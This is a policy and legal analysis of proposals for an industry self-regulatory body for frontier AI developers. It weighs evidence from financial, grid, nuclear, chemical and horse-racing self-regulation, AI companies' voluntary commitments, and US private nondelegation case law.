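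Government agencies can be exempt from the usual federal pay scales and from annual appropriations. Under the US Code's *Comparability in compensation schedules* (2019), several financial regulators set their own pay, including the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the Comptroller of the Currency and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Many financial regulators are also funded outside the annual appropriations process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Services and General Government (FSGG) FY2026 Appropriations*. The CFPB and the Comptroller have both exemptions, and the Comptroller charges fees to the banks it supervises.

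Thomas's argument about the size of the salaries is stronger. The CFPB lists a maximum base salary of $195,902, about a fifth of his benchmark, for one grade equivalent to GS-14, a senior grade on the government's general pay scale. OpenAI wants CAISI to have the flexible hiring powers that Congress gave the CHIPS programme for semiconductor manufacturing, but does not say how high the salaries could go.

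Some federal employees have earned much more. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government corporation, has paid senior executives millions of dollars a year. A TVA spokesperson quoted in OpenTheBooks' *The $15.5 Million Federal Agency CEO* said its founding Act requires "market-based and competitive" pay. So Congress can allow seven-figure public salaries by law, although the TVA is mainly a power company that has to compete with private utilities for managers.

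The TVA's recent history also shows that such pay can be hard to sustain. In March 2026 Trump asked the TVA's board to cap pay at $500,000 where its pay survey allowed (White House, *Promoting Fiscal Responsibility in Compensation Practices at the Tennessee Valley Authority*, 2026). The cap would have reduced the income of more than 200 employees and cut the pay of the chief executive, Don Moul, by over 90% (Camacho, *Why this TVA chief exec could be more challenging to replace*, 2026). Moul announced his resignation within weeks. By November the interim chief executive's pay was the lowest the TVA had ever paid for the job, in a year of record revenue (Dassow, *TVA CEO pay lowest it's ever been as revenue tops $14B*, 2026).

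The government can therefore legally pay high salaries, but those salaries are vulnerable to political pressure. Thomas's point is easier to defend in that form. Salaries at a private body would be less vulnerable but not immune, because in Thomas's design the supervising agency approves the SRO's budget. A President who disliked million-dollar salaries could press the agency to reject them.

The security clearances that Google envisions for a FARO's staff are a weaker argument for a private body, because the government grants clearances and already employs people who have them. OpenAI lists classified intelligence and secure computing among the government advantages that no private company can replicate. Google does not really dispute this, since Walker presents the FARO as a complement to classified government testing.

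### Distance from the White House

*Trump v. Slaughter* lets the President dismiss agency heads, so Thomas relies on the SRO's board for independence. Its members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Congress could not easily give an agency's leaders the same protection, which is a reason to prefer a private body.

The protection would be partial because the supervisor would answer to the President. In Thomas's design, the supervisor could reject the SRO's rules, veto candidates for its board, and write a rule itself if the SRO failed to respond adequately to a request. The board might still keep its staff and technical work steady when a new President took office, but it could not continue a policy that a determined President opposed. Giving it enough independence to do so would weaken the public control that makes the arrangement lawful.

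Some supporters hope that independence from government would also make the body more credible abroad. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, suggests that other countries may accept an independent evaluator more readily than one run solely by the US government, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations analysis predicts that allies will distrust an American body that American companies pay for. Both may be right, in which case the body would need to be independent of the industry as well as of Washington.

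### A dozen members instead of 3,200

Thomas expects an AI SRO to have perhaps a dozen members, which weakens the argument from information. An agency cannot know thousands of brokerages well, but it could station examiners at each of a dozen AI companies. Thomas says that public oversight of so few companies would be more focused and thorough. He means this to reassure readers about an SRO, but having so few companies also makes direct regulation easier. The small membership does not affect the argument about irreversible harm, and it may help with speed, since a small body should produce fewer rule changes for its supervisor to review.

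Borrowing experts would also be more awkward in frontier AI, because an engineer on loan would usually come from a direct competitor. FINRA can choose people from thousands of firms, many of which have little to do with the firm under review. Thomas thinks rivalry would encourage enforcement, because each AI company wants the others under scrutiny. But with so few members, the companies could also go easy on one another and expect the same in return.

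A dozen members paying equal shares would each supply about 8% of the budget. Thomas would avoid this dependence on members by charging the companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. That would dilute the influence of a developer such as Anthropic, but Google would pay the charge directly because it sells computing power as well as building frontier models.

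A small membership also gives incumbents more control over who can compete with them. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, who favours a FINRA-style body, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) that members should not decide which companies the rules cover. Thomas agrees and gives that decision to the supervisor. Thomas is less worried about newcomers, because compliance costs little compared with the billions of dollars already needed to build a frontier model. That is a fair answer about fees and paperwork, but it does not address a testing standard that suits the incumbents' methods and that a newcomer with a different kind of model cannot meet, however much it spends.

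## How well have industry bodies policed their own members?

The fear that members of a small industry body will go easy on one another or keep newcomers out comes partly from FINRA's history. Its predecessor, NASD, did both in the 1990s.

### Stockbrokers

NASD owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. A dealer buys shares at one price, sells them at a slightly higher one, and keeps the difference, called the spread. At the time, prices moved in eighths of a dollar. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie and Schultz (1994) examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks. In 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted an odd eighth such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. If every quote is an even eighth, the spread is at least 25 cents. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares at that spread lost $250 to dealers, twice as much as at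 a spread of one eighth.

Trading activity and the other usual influences on spreads did not explain why NASDAQ dealers avoided odd-eighth quotes, which suggested that the dealers were tacitly colluding. Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. According to *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994), dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft suddenly began using odd eighths on 27 May, and average spreads fell by nearly half. Apple's dealers followed on the next trading day.

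Godek, in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, attributed the pattern to "preference trading" rather than collusion. Under this practice, brokers send orders to a favoured dealer who matches the best price on offer. A dealer who narrows the spread then wins little extra business, so spreads can stay wide without any agreement. This may explain part of the pattern, but spreads changed overnight in May 1994 without a similarly sudden change in how brokers routed orders. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) suggest that dealers could have enforced collusion because Nasdaq quotes showed who had posted them. Dealers could harass or refuse to trade with anyone who undercut the rest. When electronic networks later let dealers quote anonymously, odd prices were more common in the anonymous quotes.

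The SEC published its own investigation of NASD in August 1996 and concluded that NASD had evidence of the pricing convention and failed to pursue it, that it was lax about dealers who reported trades late or refused to honour their quotes, and that dealers had too much influence over its affairs. The SEC censured NASD, which agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better surveillance and enforcement. NASD also moved its regulatory work into a separate subsidiary and gave the public more seats on its boards. Dealers paid more than $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits. NASD improved, but only after two professors, the press, private lawyers and two federal agencies had done the work of policing its members.

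The fraud of Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, is often cited against FINRA as well. NASD and then FINRA examined his brokerage for years without discovering that the investment business he ran beside it was a Ponzi scheme. FINRA argued in its defence that it had no jurisdiction over investment advice. The SEC did have jurisdiction, but it also missed the fraud. Its inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had conducted three examinations and two investigations without competently checking whether he was making any trades. The case suggests that two regulators can each miss a fraud that falls partly in the other's territory, but it is poor evidence that a public agency would outperform a private one.

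For *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru assembled the records of all US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015, mostly from a public database that FINRA runs. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, such as a settled customer complaint or a regulatory penalty, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15%. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. The study has no comparison group of advisers under a purely public regulator, so it cannot show whether the SEC would have done better. It does show that FINRA lets many known offenders keep working, although FINRA deserves credit for letting customers look them up.

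More recent complaints are that FINRA is too lenient towards firms. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, who says some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than proper compliance. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that seemed to qualify. SLCG advises law firms that sue brokers, so it has an interest in finding bad ones, but it used public data that FINRA also had.

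### Power grids and nuclear plants

The electricity industry is one of the more useful comparisons because it tried a voluntary body first and a compulsory one later. After a blackout across the north-eastern United States and Ontario in 1965, utilities set up what became the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), whose reliability rules were voluntary for almost four decades. On 14 August 2003, power lines belonging to the Ohio utility FirstEnergy sagged into trees that the company had not trimmed, and the failure spread, cutting power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The two governments' joint task force found several violations of NERC's policies, but NERC had no power to fine anyone for them.

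The task force's main recommendation was to make the rules binding. Congress did so in 2005, and since June 2007 NERC has been able to impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, subject to review by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. In 2019 NERC fined a utility, widely reported to be Duke Energy, $10 million for 127 violations of its security rules.

It is hard to say whether the grid is more reliable as a result, because blackouts on the scale of 2003 are too rare to show a trend. A smaller test came in Texas, where a freeze shut down power plants in February 2011. Staff of NERC and the federal commission then recommended ways to prepare plants for winter, but many plant owners ignored the advice. In February 2021 another freeze cut off power to more than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. NERC had the power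 to punish, but it did not prevent a disaster it had foreseen, because it had left the advice voluntary. Binding cold-weather standards followed in 2023.

Supporters of self-regulation like the example of nuclear power best. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees studied INPO through interviews and documents in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), so titled because one more accident at the worst plant might have closed all the others. Teams that include staff from other utilities inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO reads the grades aloud to the assembled chief executives, which embarrasses badly run companies in front of their peers. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

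Emergency reactor shutdowns, a common measure of how smoothly a plant runs, fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was tightening its own rules over the same years, and nobody can cleanly separate the effect of those rules from that of the industry's self-policing.

Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that INPO needed the Commission to make peer pressure work. INPO criticised the plant's management repeatedly during the 1980s, with little result. In March 1987 the Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. But both bodies missed a serious problem at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant owned by FirstEnergy, the company whose lines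 started the 2003 blackout. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten a large hole almost through the reactor's lid.

### Chemicals and horse racing

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that every member had to adopt. Members reported on their own progress, and the association had no explicit sanctions for those who fell short.

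Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic emissions that plants must report to the federal government to compare members' plants with similar non-member plants from 1987 to 1996. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. Companies chose whether to join, so the difference may partly reflect which kinds of company did. Still, the result is the opposite of what the programme promised, and King and Lenox take it as a warning that under a code without penalties, a company can benefit from the association's reputation and leave the expense to others.

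Later work by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found that Responsible Care did not cut pollution. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) estimated that the program raised members' toxicity-weighted emissions by about 16% relative to comparable plants. But a companion paper the same year estimated that it reduced accidents by about 69%. A likely reason is that an explosion makes the news and hurts the whole industry, as Bhopal did, while steady emissions rarely attract much notice. The accident result is more relevant to AI, where the main fear is of accidents and misuse. It is also the best evidence that a code without formal penalties can sometimes work.

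A private body, the Horseracing Authority, has regulated most US racetracks since July 2022 under a federal statute. The Jockey Club, which keeps the national injury database, recorded 1.39 horse deaths per 1,000 starts in 2021, the last full year before the Authority took over. At tracks under the Authority, the rate was 1.23 in 2023 and 0.90 in 2024.

That comparison overstates the Authority's effect, because deaths were already falling. The national rate was 2.00 in 2009 and fell by about 3% a year before the Authority existed. At that pace, it would have been about 1.27 in 2024. The actual rate was well below that, but other things changed too, including track surfaces and the veterinary checks that California introduced after a run of deaths at Santa Anita in 2019.

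It is better to compare the Authority's tracks with tracks outside its reach, which exist partly because of litigation, than with their own past. The fatality rate at the outside tracks rose from 1.63 in 2023 to 1.76 in 2024, while the rate at the Authority's tracks fell by 27%. This is encouraging for a compulsory private body under a public supervisor. But the comparison isn't conclusive, because it covers one year's change at a few outside tracks that were more dangerous to begin with, and because trainers can move their weaker horses to wherever the rules are looser.

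### How AI companies have kept their promises

AI companies have no compulsory industry body whose record could be judged, but some have made voluntary commitments. In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting, and nine more companies signed later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13%.

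The weakest area was the security of model weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but the individual scores fit the lower figure.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government. The best area was watermarking and tracing AI-generated content, at 92%, but several companies got full marks because they made no audio or images to watermark.

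These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that guards its weights carefully but doesn't say so scores zero, even though it may have a good security reason for its silence. The commitments were also vague enough that the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their judgements. But the White House set up no way to check compliance, so outsiders have no better measure. A company that keeps its promise in secret does little to reassure a competitor deciding whether to keep the same promise.

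The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. This is mildly encouraging for an AI SRO, whose members would largely be the same companies. But it doesn't show that joining the forum made them behave better, because they are also among the richest companies on the list and have more safety staff, and several of the others barely develop frontier models.

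Twenty companies made more demanding promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks setting out which risks they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese companies, had not published a framework, so outsiders had no published limits to hold them to.

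Twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, drawing on how older industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. The grades were low, though Stelling and colleagues allow that this may be natural in such a young field. Their more serious complaint is that the wording is too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do in a given situation, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments. That is a problem for Google's FARO, whose first-stage auditors would check companies against these frameworks, because an auditor cannot find a breach of a commitment that has no definite content.

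The White House accord of September 2026 has some of these weaknesses. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies already did, or had already promised, several of the things it calls for. The accord does add an outside auditor, which the 2023 commitments lacked. But Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight.

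Developers do sometimes restrain themselves voluntarily. The day before the companies signed, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and Sam Altman said that pacing its progress sometimes meant not training a model. Anthropic, however, dropped a safety guarantee. A company may well stop for a few weeks when it finds a fault in its own product, but the voluntary record gives little reason to expect it to hold back for longer while a rival goes ahead.

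### Would the companies capture their regulator?

Critics of an AI self-regulatory organization (SRO) think it would be captured from the start, meaning that it would serve the companies it regulates. Those companies would pay for it, lend it staff, help write its tests and sit on its board. An evaluator there would know that her next employer was probably one of the five or six companies she was evaluating. Even without bribery or conspiracy, people who all come from the same laboratories will tend to share an idea of which risks are serious and which precautions are reasonable, and the public would have no easy way to tell when they were wrong.

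*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (Steele, 2026) draws on the history of finance to argue that self-regulatory organizations (SROs) could be one part of AI regulation but never the whole of it. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official now at the left-leaning Roosevelt Institute, sees the challenge as regulating AI without locking in a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense. In *Fear Itself*, the institute's president, Wilkins (2026), finds it suspicious that companies warn about their own technology while asking for more room to regulate themselves. She wants workers and civil society to have a say as well.

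Credit rating agencies, another warning from finance, may resemble the proposed AI evaluators more closely than FINRA does. They are private companies that grade the safety of bonds. In 1975 the SEC began writing the grades of certain recognised agencies into its rules on how much capital brokers must hold, so a private opinion acquired legal consequences. By then the agencies were starting to charge bond issuers instead of the investors who relied on the grades. An issuer that disliked one agency's grade could try another. Inflated ratings played a major role in the bubble that burst in 2008, according to Brookings' *Credit rating agency reform is incomplete*. The official inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded.

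An AI developer that hires its own auditor, as the September accord provides, is in much the same position as a bond issuer that hires its own rating agency. The analogy is weaker for a single compulsory SRO, because a developer that disliked the result could not go elsewhere, though it would still pay the evaluator's wages. A certificate can also make matters worse, as in the 2008 financial crisis, if people who would otherwise have been careful rely on it.

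Thomas argues in *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* that capture is a risk under every form of regulation, and also under the present lack of it. In Thomas's view, technology companies already have enormous influence through private lobbying, and a self-regulatory organization (SRO) would replace that with a formal public process in which government and outsiders have a defined part. Filing a rule with an agency and opening it to comment does leave a record, unlike a private meeting at the White House. But "replace" is too strong, since the companies could use the new process and still lobby the supervisor, Congress and the President.

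Another defence rests on FINRA's results. Gruver (2026), in *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*, credits it with protecting investors while making investing cheaper and more widely available, and contrasts America's flourishing capital markets with Europe's. Gruver, a retired partner at Goldman Sachs, does not measure how much FINRA contributed to these outcomes. American and European markets differ in many other ways, including their pension systems and the size of their home market, and the SEC also regulates American finance.

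The third answer is that self-regulation could be politically palatable where a new agency is not. CEPA, a Washington policy institute, makes this argument in *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*. It notes that California's SB 1047 would originally have created a new state division to set and enforce standards for AI developers, and that the bill changed drastically after the industry opposed it. Kahn comes to a similar conclusion about the Trump administration. If the alternative is no binding rules, an SRO somewhat captured by the industry might be an improvement. But it might also reduce the pressure for anything better, as critics fear, and neither side can prove its forecast.

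### Would it keep competitors out?

NASD is again an uncomfortable precedent because, besides being too lenient with its leading members, it was too harsh with firms that threatened their profits. In the 1990s a group of small day-trading firms made money by trading against Nasdaq dealers who were slow to update their prices, and the dealers hated them for it. The SEC's 1996 report found that NASD had enforced its rules with particular zeal against these firms and had put unjustified obstacles in the way of some that applied for membership.

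Members of an AI body could hold back competitors in subtler ways. They could choose tests that suit their own models, demand security arrangements that only a giant company can afford, or take longer to review a newcomer's model than their own. Each measure would have a respectable safety argument, and some would be justified. Open models would be especially vulnerable, because a developer that publishes its weights can't promise to monitor users or withdraw the model later. A rule that required either would look neutral but would prevent developers from releasing open models. Most of the people best qualified to judge whether the rule was necessary would work for companies that sell access to closed models.

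Gruver applies this objection to a government agency instead. He thinks leading AI companies favour an agency because it would protect their dominance from new entrants, and he would give an SRO strong legal safeguards against becoming a cartel. He is right that public licensing can shelter incumbents too. But Google and Hassabis lead the campaign for the private model, so if large companies' support counts against an agency, it also counts against an SRO.

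Joseph Hoefer concedes in the Washington Examiner that capture is a special danger when a body has only a handful of members. He suggests that any compulsory scheme should expire after five years unless Congress votes to renew it, and that the body should have to prove by then that it has improved security without becoming a cartel for the largest laboratories. An expiry date would at least force a review, but the SRO itself might by then be the only organisation with the data and expertise to conduct it.

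### What the better bodies had in common

Four conditions recur in the cases above: an outside threat, members who can be harmed by one another's accidents, a small membership, and severe penalties. The table compares these conditions with AI's voluntary arrangements as of late 2026.

| | Outside threat | Exposure to a member's accident | Few members | Real penalties | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
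| NASD in the early 1990s | The SEC, slow to act | Slight | No | Yes, but sparing with large dealers | Poor |
| NERC before 2007 | Weak | Strong | No | None | Failed in 2003 |
| INPO | Strong | Strong | Yes | Insurance costs, and closure by the public regulator | Good |
| Responsible Care | Moderate | Strong for explosions, slight for pollution | Fewer than 200 | None | Better on accidents than on pollution |
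| Horseracing Authority | Strong | Moderate | No | Fines and suspensions | Promising but recent |
| AI commitments | Real but erratic | Partial | Yes | None | Patchy |

Shared exposure to one another's failures is not enough to make members police each other well. Grid operators depended heavily on one another, yet FirstEnergy saved money on tree-trimming and its neighbours bore much of the cost. INPO's members were interdependent in the same way, but they also faced inspectors who visited every plant and a public agency that could close one. A small membership lets members watch each other, but it also makes a quiet understanding easier to maintain, as it probably did among the dealers in each Nasdaq stock.

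The AI industry has few members. *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, in Hürriyet Daily News, notes that the September accord is not legally enforceable, so the industry lacks real penalties. A statute could create them.

The outside threat is harder to judge. The government showed in June 2026 that it could disrupt a developer's business within days, when it used export controls against Anthropic. But on the day of the accord Trump promised never to stifle the technology. A threat disciplines an industry when companies can predict what will trigger it, as a nuclear utility can predict what will happen if its operators fall asleep. AI companies could reasonably conclude that their standing with the White House matters more than their test results.

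The nuclear comparison is weakest on how much companies suffer from one another's accidents. American utilities in the 1980s were mostly regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by teaching each other how to run a reactor. Federal law also makes every reactor owner contribute to the compensation if the damage from an accident at another plant exceeds that plant's insurance. AI developers compete for the same customers and have no such compensation pool. A catastrophe would probably bring restrictions on all of them, but after a lesser failure, such as a leaked model or an embarrassing hack, customers may move to a rival.

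## When may a private body write rules that bind an industry?

Congress could let a private AI body impose the binding rules and penalties that voluntary commitments lack. But under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give governmental power to a private party that no public official controls. Courts therefore require subordination, which means that a private body may help regulate an industry if a public agency keeps real authority over it.

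### Two doctrines with similar names

The better-known nondelegation doctrine limits the power Congress can give to government agencies. It rests on Article I of the Constitution, which vests in Congress all the legislative powers it grants. The Supreme Court explained in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025) that a statute satisfies this doctrine if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Nearly every statute does, and the Court has struck down laws for lacking one only twice, both times in 1935. A statute telling an agency to regulate models that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon would very probably be specific enough.

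The private nondelegation doctrine applies when the government gives power to someone outside it, even with precise instructions. Its textual basis is less settled. Some judges rely on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government to take liberty or property without due process of law. Others rely on the clauses that give legislative power to Congress and executive power to the President, which they read as leaving none for anyone else.

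### Coal, tobacco and telephone bills

The leading case against private regulators is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1936. A 1935 statute let companies that mined more than two thirds of the nation's coal, together with a majority of miners, set maximum working hours for the whole industry. Similar majorities in each district could set minimum wages. The companies' votes were weighted by tonnage, so a few large producers could outvote many small ones.

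A company could in theory refuse the code, but the Act taxed coal at 15% of its price and refunded nine tenths of the tax to companies that accepted. On $100,000 of coal, a company that accepted paid $1,500 and one that refused paid $15,000. The federal government also would not buy coal from a company that refused. The Court said that accepting on these terms was a surrender to force. That reasoning weakens the argument that brokers consent to FINRA's rules by joining it.

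The Court held the scheme unconstitutional. It reasoned that producing coal is a private activity but regulating other people's production is a governmental one, and that Congress had entrusted that regulation to "private persons whose interests may be and often are adverse" to those of their competitors. The majority based this part of its ruling on due process, and *A Modest Revision of Accepted Wisdom* (2017) reads the case the same way. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes, writing separately, treated the lack of due process and the delegation of legislative power as separate faults.

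Three years later Hughes wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), which upheld a law that gave private parties a role in regulation. Tobacco auctions sold about one basket every ten seconds, and the buyers' experts knew the grades of leaf far better than the farmers did. Congress let the Secretary of Agriculture set official grades and require federal inspection at an auction market, but only if two thirds of the growers who voted in a referendum agreed. At Oxford, North Carolina, about a quarter of the growers polled returned ballots, and about 94% of those were in favour. The warehousemen who ran the auctions had no vote, and they sued.

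The challengers lost because the referendum was only a condition on a regulation that Congress had already made. The growers could decide whether inspection came to their market but had no say in what the inspectors would do there, whereas the coal producers had chosen the actual hours and wages.

Congress had meanwhile passed a new coal law that let boards of coal companies propose minimum prices but gave the final decision to a government agency, which could approve, reject or change them. The companies still had as much reason to want high prices, but in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) the Court called the arrangement "unquestionably valid" because the boards worked under the agency's "authority and surveillance".

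*Consumers' Research* applied the same reasoning to a charge on telephone bills. Federal law makes telecommunications carriers pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Each quarter the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate they pay:

rate = the fund's projected expenses ÷ the carriers' projected revenue

For the first quarter of 2022, telecom carriers owed 25.2% of their projected revenue to fund the FCC's subsidies, so a carrier expecting $10 million in revenue owed $2.52 million. A private non-profit company produces the revenue and cost projections used to set that rate. It adds up the carriers' own revenue estimates and works out what the subsidies will cost under the FCC's rules. The group Consumers' Research argued that this company was in effect setting the charge.

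The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and reviews afresh any complaint about its decisions. The company may not make policy and must ask the FCC what unclear rules mean. Above all, its projections have no effect until the FCC adopts them.

The challengers also objected that the FCC's regulations treat each quarter's rate as "deemed approved" after 14 days, which seemed to let private figures become law by default. The Court replied that the FCC has by then already reviewed the projections, calculated the rate and published it, and that the 14 days only give it a chance to change its mind.

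A FINRA rule, by contrast, can take effect because the SEC missed its deadline. *Consumers' Research* does not endorse that arrangement, and its reasoning counts against it. Under a cautious AI statute, a proposed rule would fail if the agency did not act by the deadline, but the industry would then lose its protection against a slow agency.

The challengers also complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's figures. The Court said it does not matter how often an agency disagrees with its private helper, so long as nothing takes effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". An agency could approve everything an AI body sent it and the arrangement would still be lawful, so the doctrine does little to address Hammond's worry that supervising agencies defer too much.

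The Supreme Court also rejected a theory that would have threatened any AI scheme with several layers of delegation. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had ruled that Congress's delegation to the FCC and the FCC's reliance on a private company were unconstitutional in combination, even if each was lawful alone. The Supreme Court reasoned that the doctrines limiting public and private delegation address different problems, so combining two lawful delegations does not make them unconstitutional.

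### One paragraph in the Horseracing Act

The Universal Service Administrative Company, the private body that assists the FCC, mostly does calculations. A private body that wrote safety rules for frontier models would make policy, so the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority is a much better comparison.

Under a 2020 Act of Congress, the Authority writes national rules on doping, medication and track safety for thoroughbred racing. It sends each proposal to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which publishes it for comment and has 60 days to decide. Under the original Act, the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the Act and with the rules it had already approved, even if it thought the rule unwise. When people objected to the Authority's rules on horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's views.

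In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit struck down this rulemaking power on a facial challenge, a claim that a law is invalid in all or nearly all its applications. It did so because the Authority made the policy choices and the FTC could not second-guess them, which left the private body in charge. Before the end of the year Congress amended the Horseracing Act to let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. Congress took those words from the Maloney Act, which gives the SEC a similar power over FINRA. The original Horseracing Act had copied much of the Maloney Act but left this power out.

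The horseracing litigation resembles an experiment because one paragraph of the statute changed while the industry, the private body and the agency stayed the same. The Fifth Circuit then changed its answer, holding in 2024 that the amendment had cured the defect in rulemaking. The Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*, and it reached the same conclusion about rulemaking in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026).

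The Sixth Circuit has ruled only on the amended Act. It upheld the Act for a second time in December 2025, finding that the FTC has "ultimate discretion" over the rules, according to a summary in the State Bar of Michigan's *State of OK v. United States* (2026). Courthouse News' *Horse racing authority gets fresh OK from Sixth Circuit* (2025) quotes Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton's view that the FTC's powers make "clear who is in charge and who has the final say". The Eighth Circuit accepted the rulemaking in 2024, but the Supreme Court set that judgment aside for reconsideration. The Eighth Circuit had not ruled again by June 2026. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits still disagree about the Authority's power to punish.

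Horse owners who opposed the Act reasonably argued that the Authority still writes every rule first and that the FTC must still approve any rule that passes the consistency check. The Fifth Circuit answered that the check now covers policy too, because the FTC can write its own rules and the Authority's proposals must be consistent with them.

Texas pointed out that the FTC neither appoints the Authority's board nor approves its budget, whereas the FCC does both for its private helper. The judges thought this mattered much less than the FTC's final say over the content of every rule before it takes effect. Government control over appointments and money would strengthen an AI statute, but the Horseracing Act survived because the FTC must approve rules in advance and can rewrite them.

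The horse owners' argument about timing is the most relevant to AI. The FTC can use its new power only on rules that the Authority has already issued, and it has to use ordinary rulemaking, which is slow. In the meantime, people might have to obey a rule that the FTC wanted to change. The court replied that the FTC could postpone a rule's starting date or use emergency rulemaking, and that a possible gap does not make the whole Act invalid. But it did not rule out an as-applied challenge, a lawsuit by someone whom the gap had actually harmed.

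### Benchmarks that change every quarter

If Hassabis's quarterly test updates took effect on filing, as Thomas suggested for new benchmarks, they would be hard to reconcile with approval in advance. Suppose an AI body introduces a new test of biological risk on 1 January and replaces it on 1 April. If the agency needs six months to amend a rule, the test will have been replaced before the agency can change it. A developer that failed the test in February and had to hold back its model would have a strong as-applied challenge, because no public official would have approved the test it failed.

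FINRA's fast track is a partial precedent because it covers only certain kinds of rule change. Copying FINRA also wouldn't guarantee protection from a constitutional challenge, since the Fifth Circuit expressly took no position on whether the SEC's relationship with FINRA is constitutional.

The telephone fund offers a better answer, since it also runs on a quarterly timetable. The private company files its expense projections at least 60 days before each quarter and its revenue projections at least 30 days before. The FCC reviews them, publishes the rate and then has another 14 days to reconsider. An AI body could likewise file a new benchmark 60 days before it takes effect, and the agency could approve or change it within that period. The agency would probably have to review the questions in confidence, because Hassabis wants to keep the tests secret from developers.

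The agency could also approve a standard once and let the private body replace test questions within it. The standard would state which danger the test measures, how it measures it and what score triggers further duties. Replacing leaked questions with equally hard ones would then resemble the calculations that the FCC's private administrator does. Raising the pass mark or testing for a new danger would be a policy decision and would need the agency's approval each time.

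Whether two sets of questions are "equally hard" is a matter of judgment. If a score of 50% triggers extra safeguards, and a model scores 48% on the old questions and 52% on the new ones, changing the questions has changed that developer's legal duties. The agency could require the body to run both versions on the same models and to seek approval for any change that moved a model across the threshold. This would delay only the updates that matter most to developers, but those are probably also the most important for safety.

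In an emergency the agency could approve a new test the same day, because the doctrine requires an official decision but sets no minimum time for making one.

### Who decides which developers are covered?

Letting a private body set the threshold for its own membership raises a bigger constitutional problem than letting it update a test. Hassabis's Standards Body would set its own threshold, and Google's FARO might.

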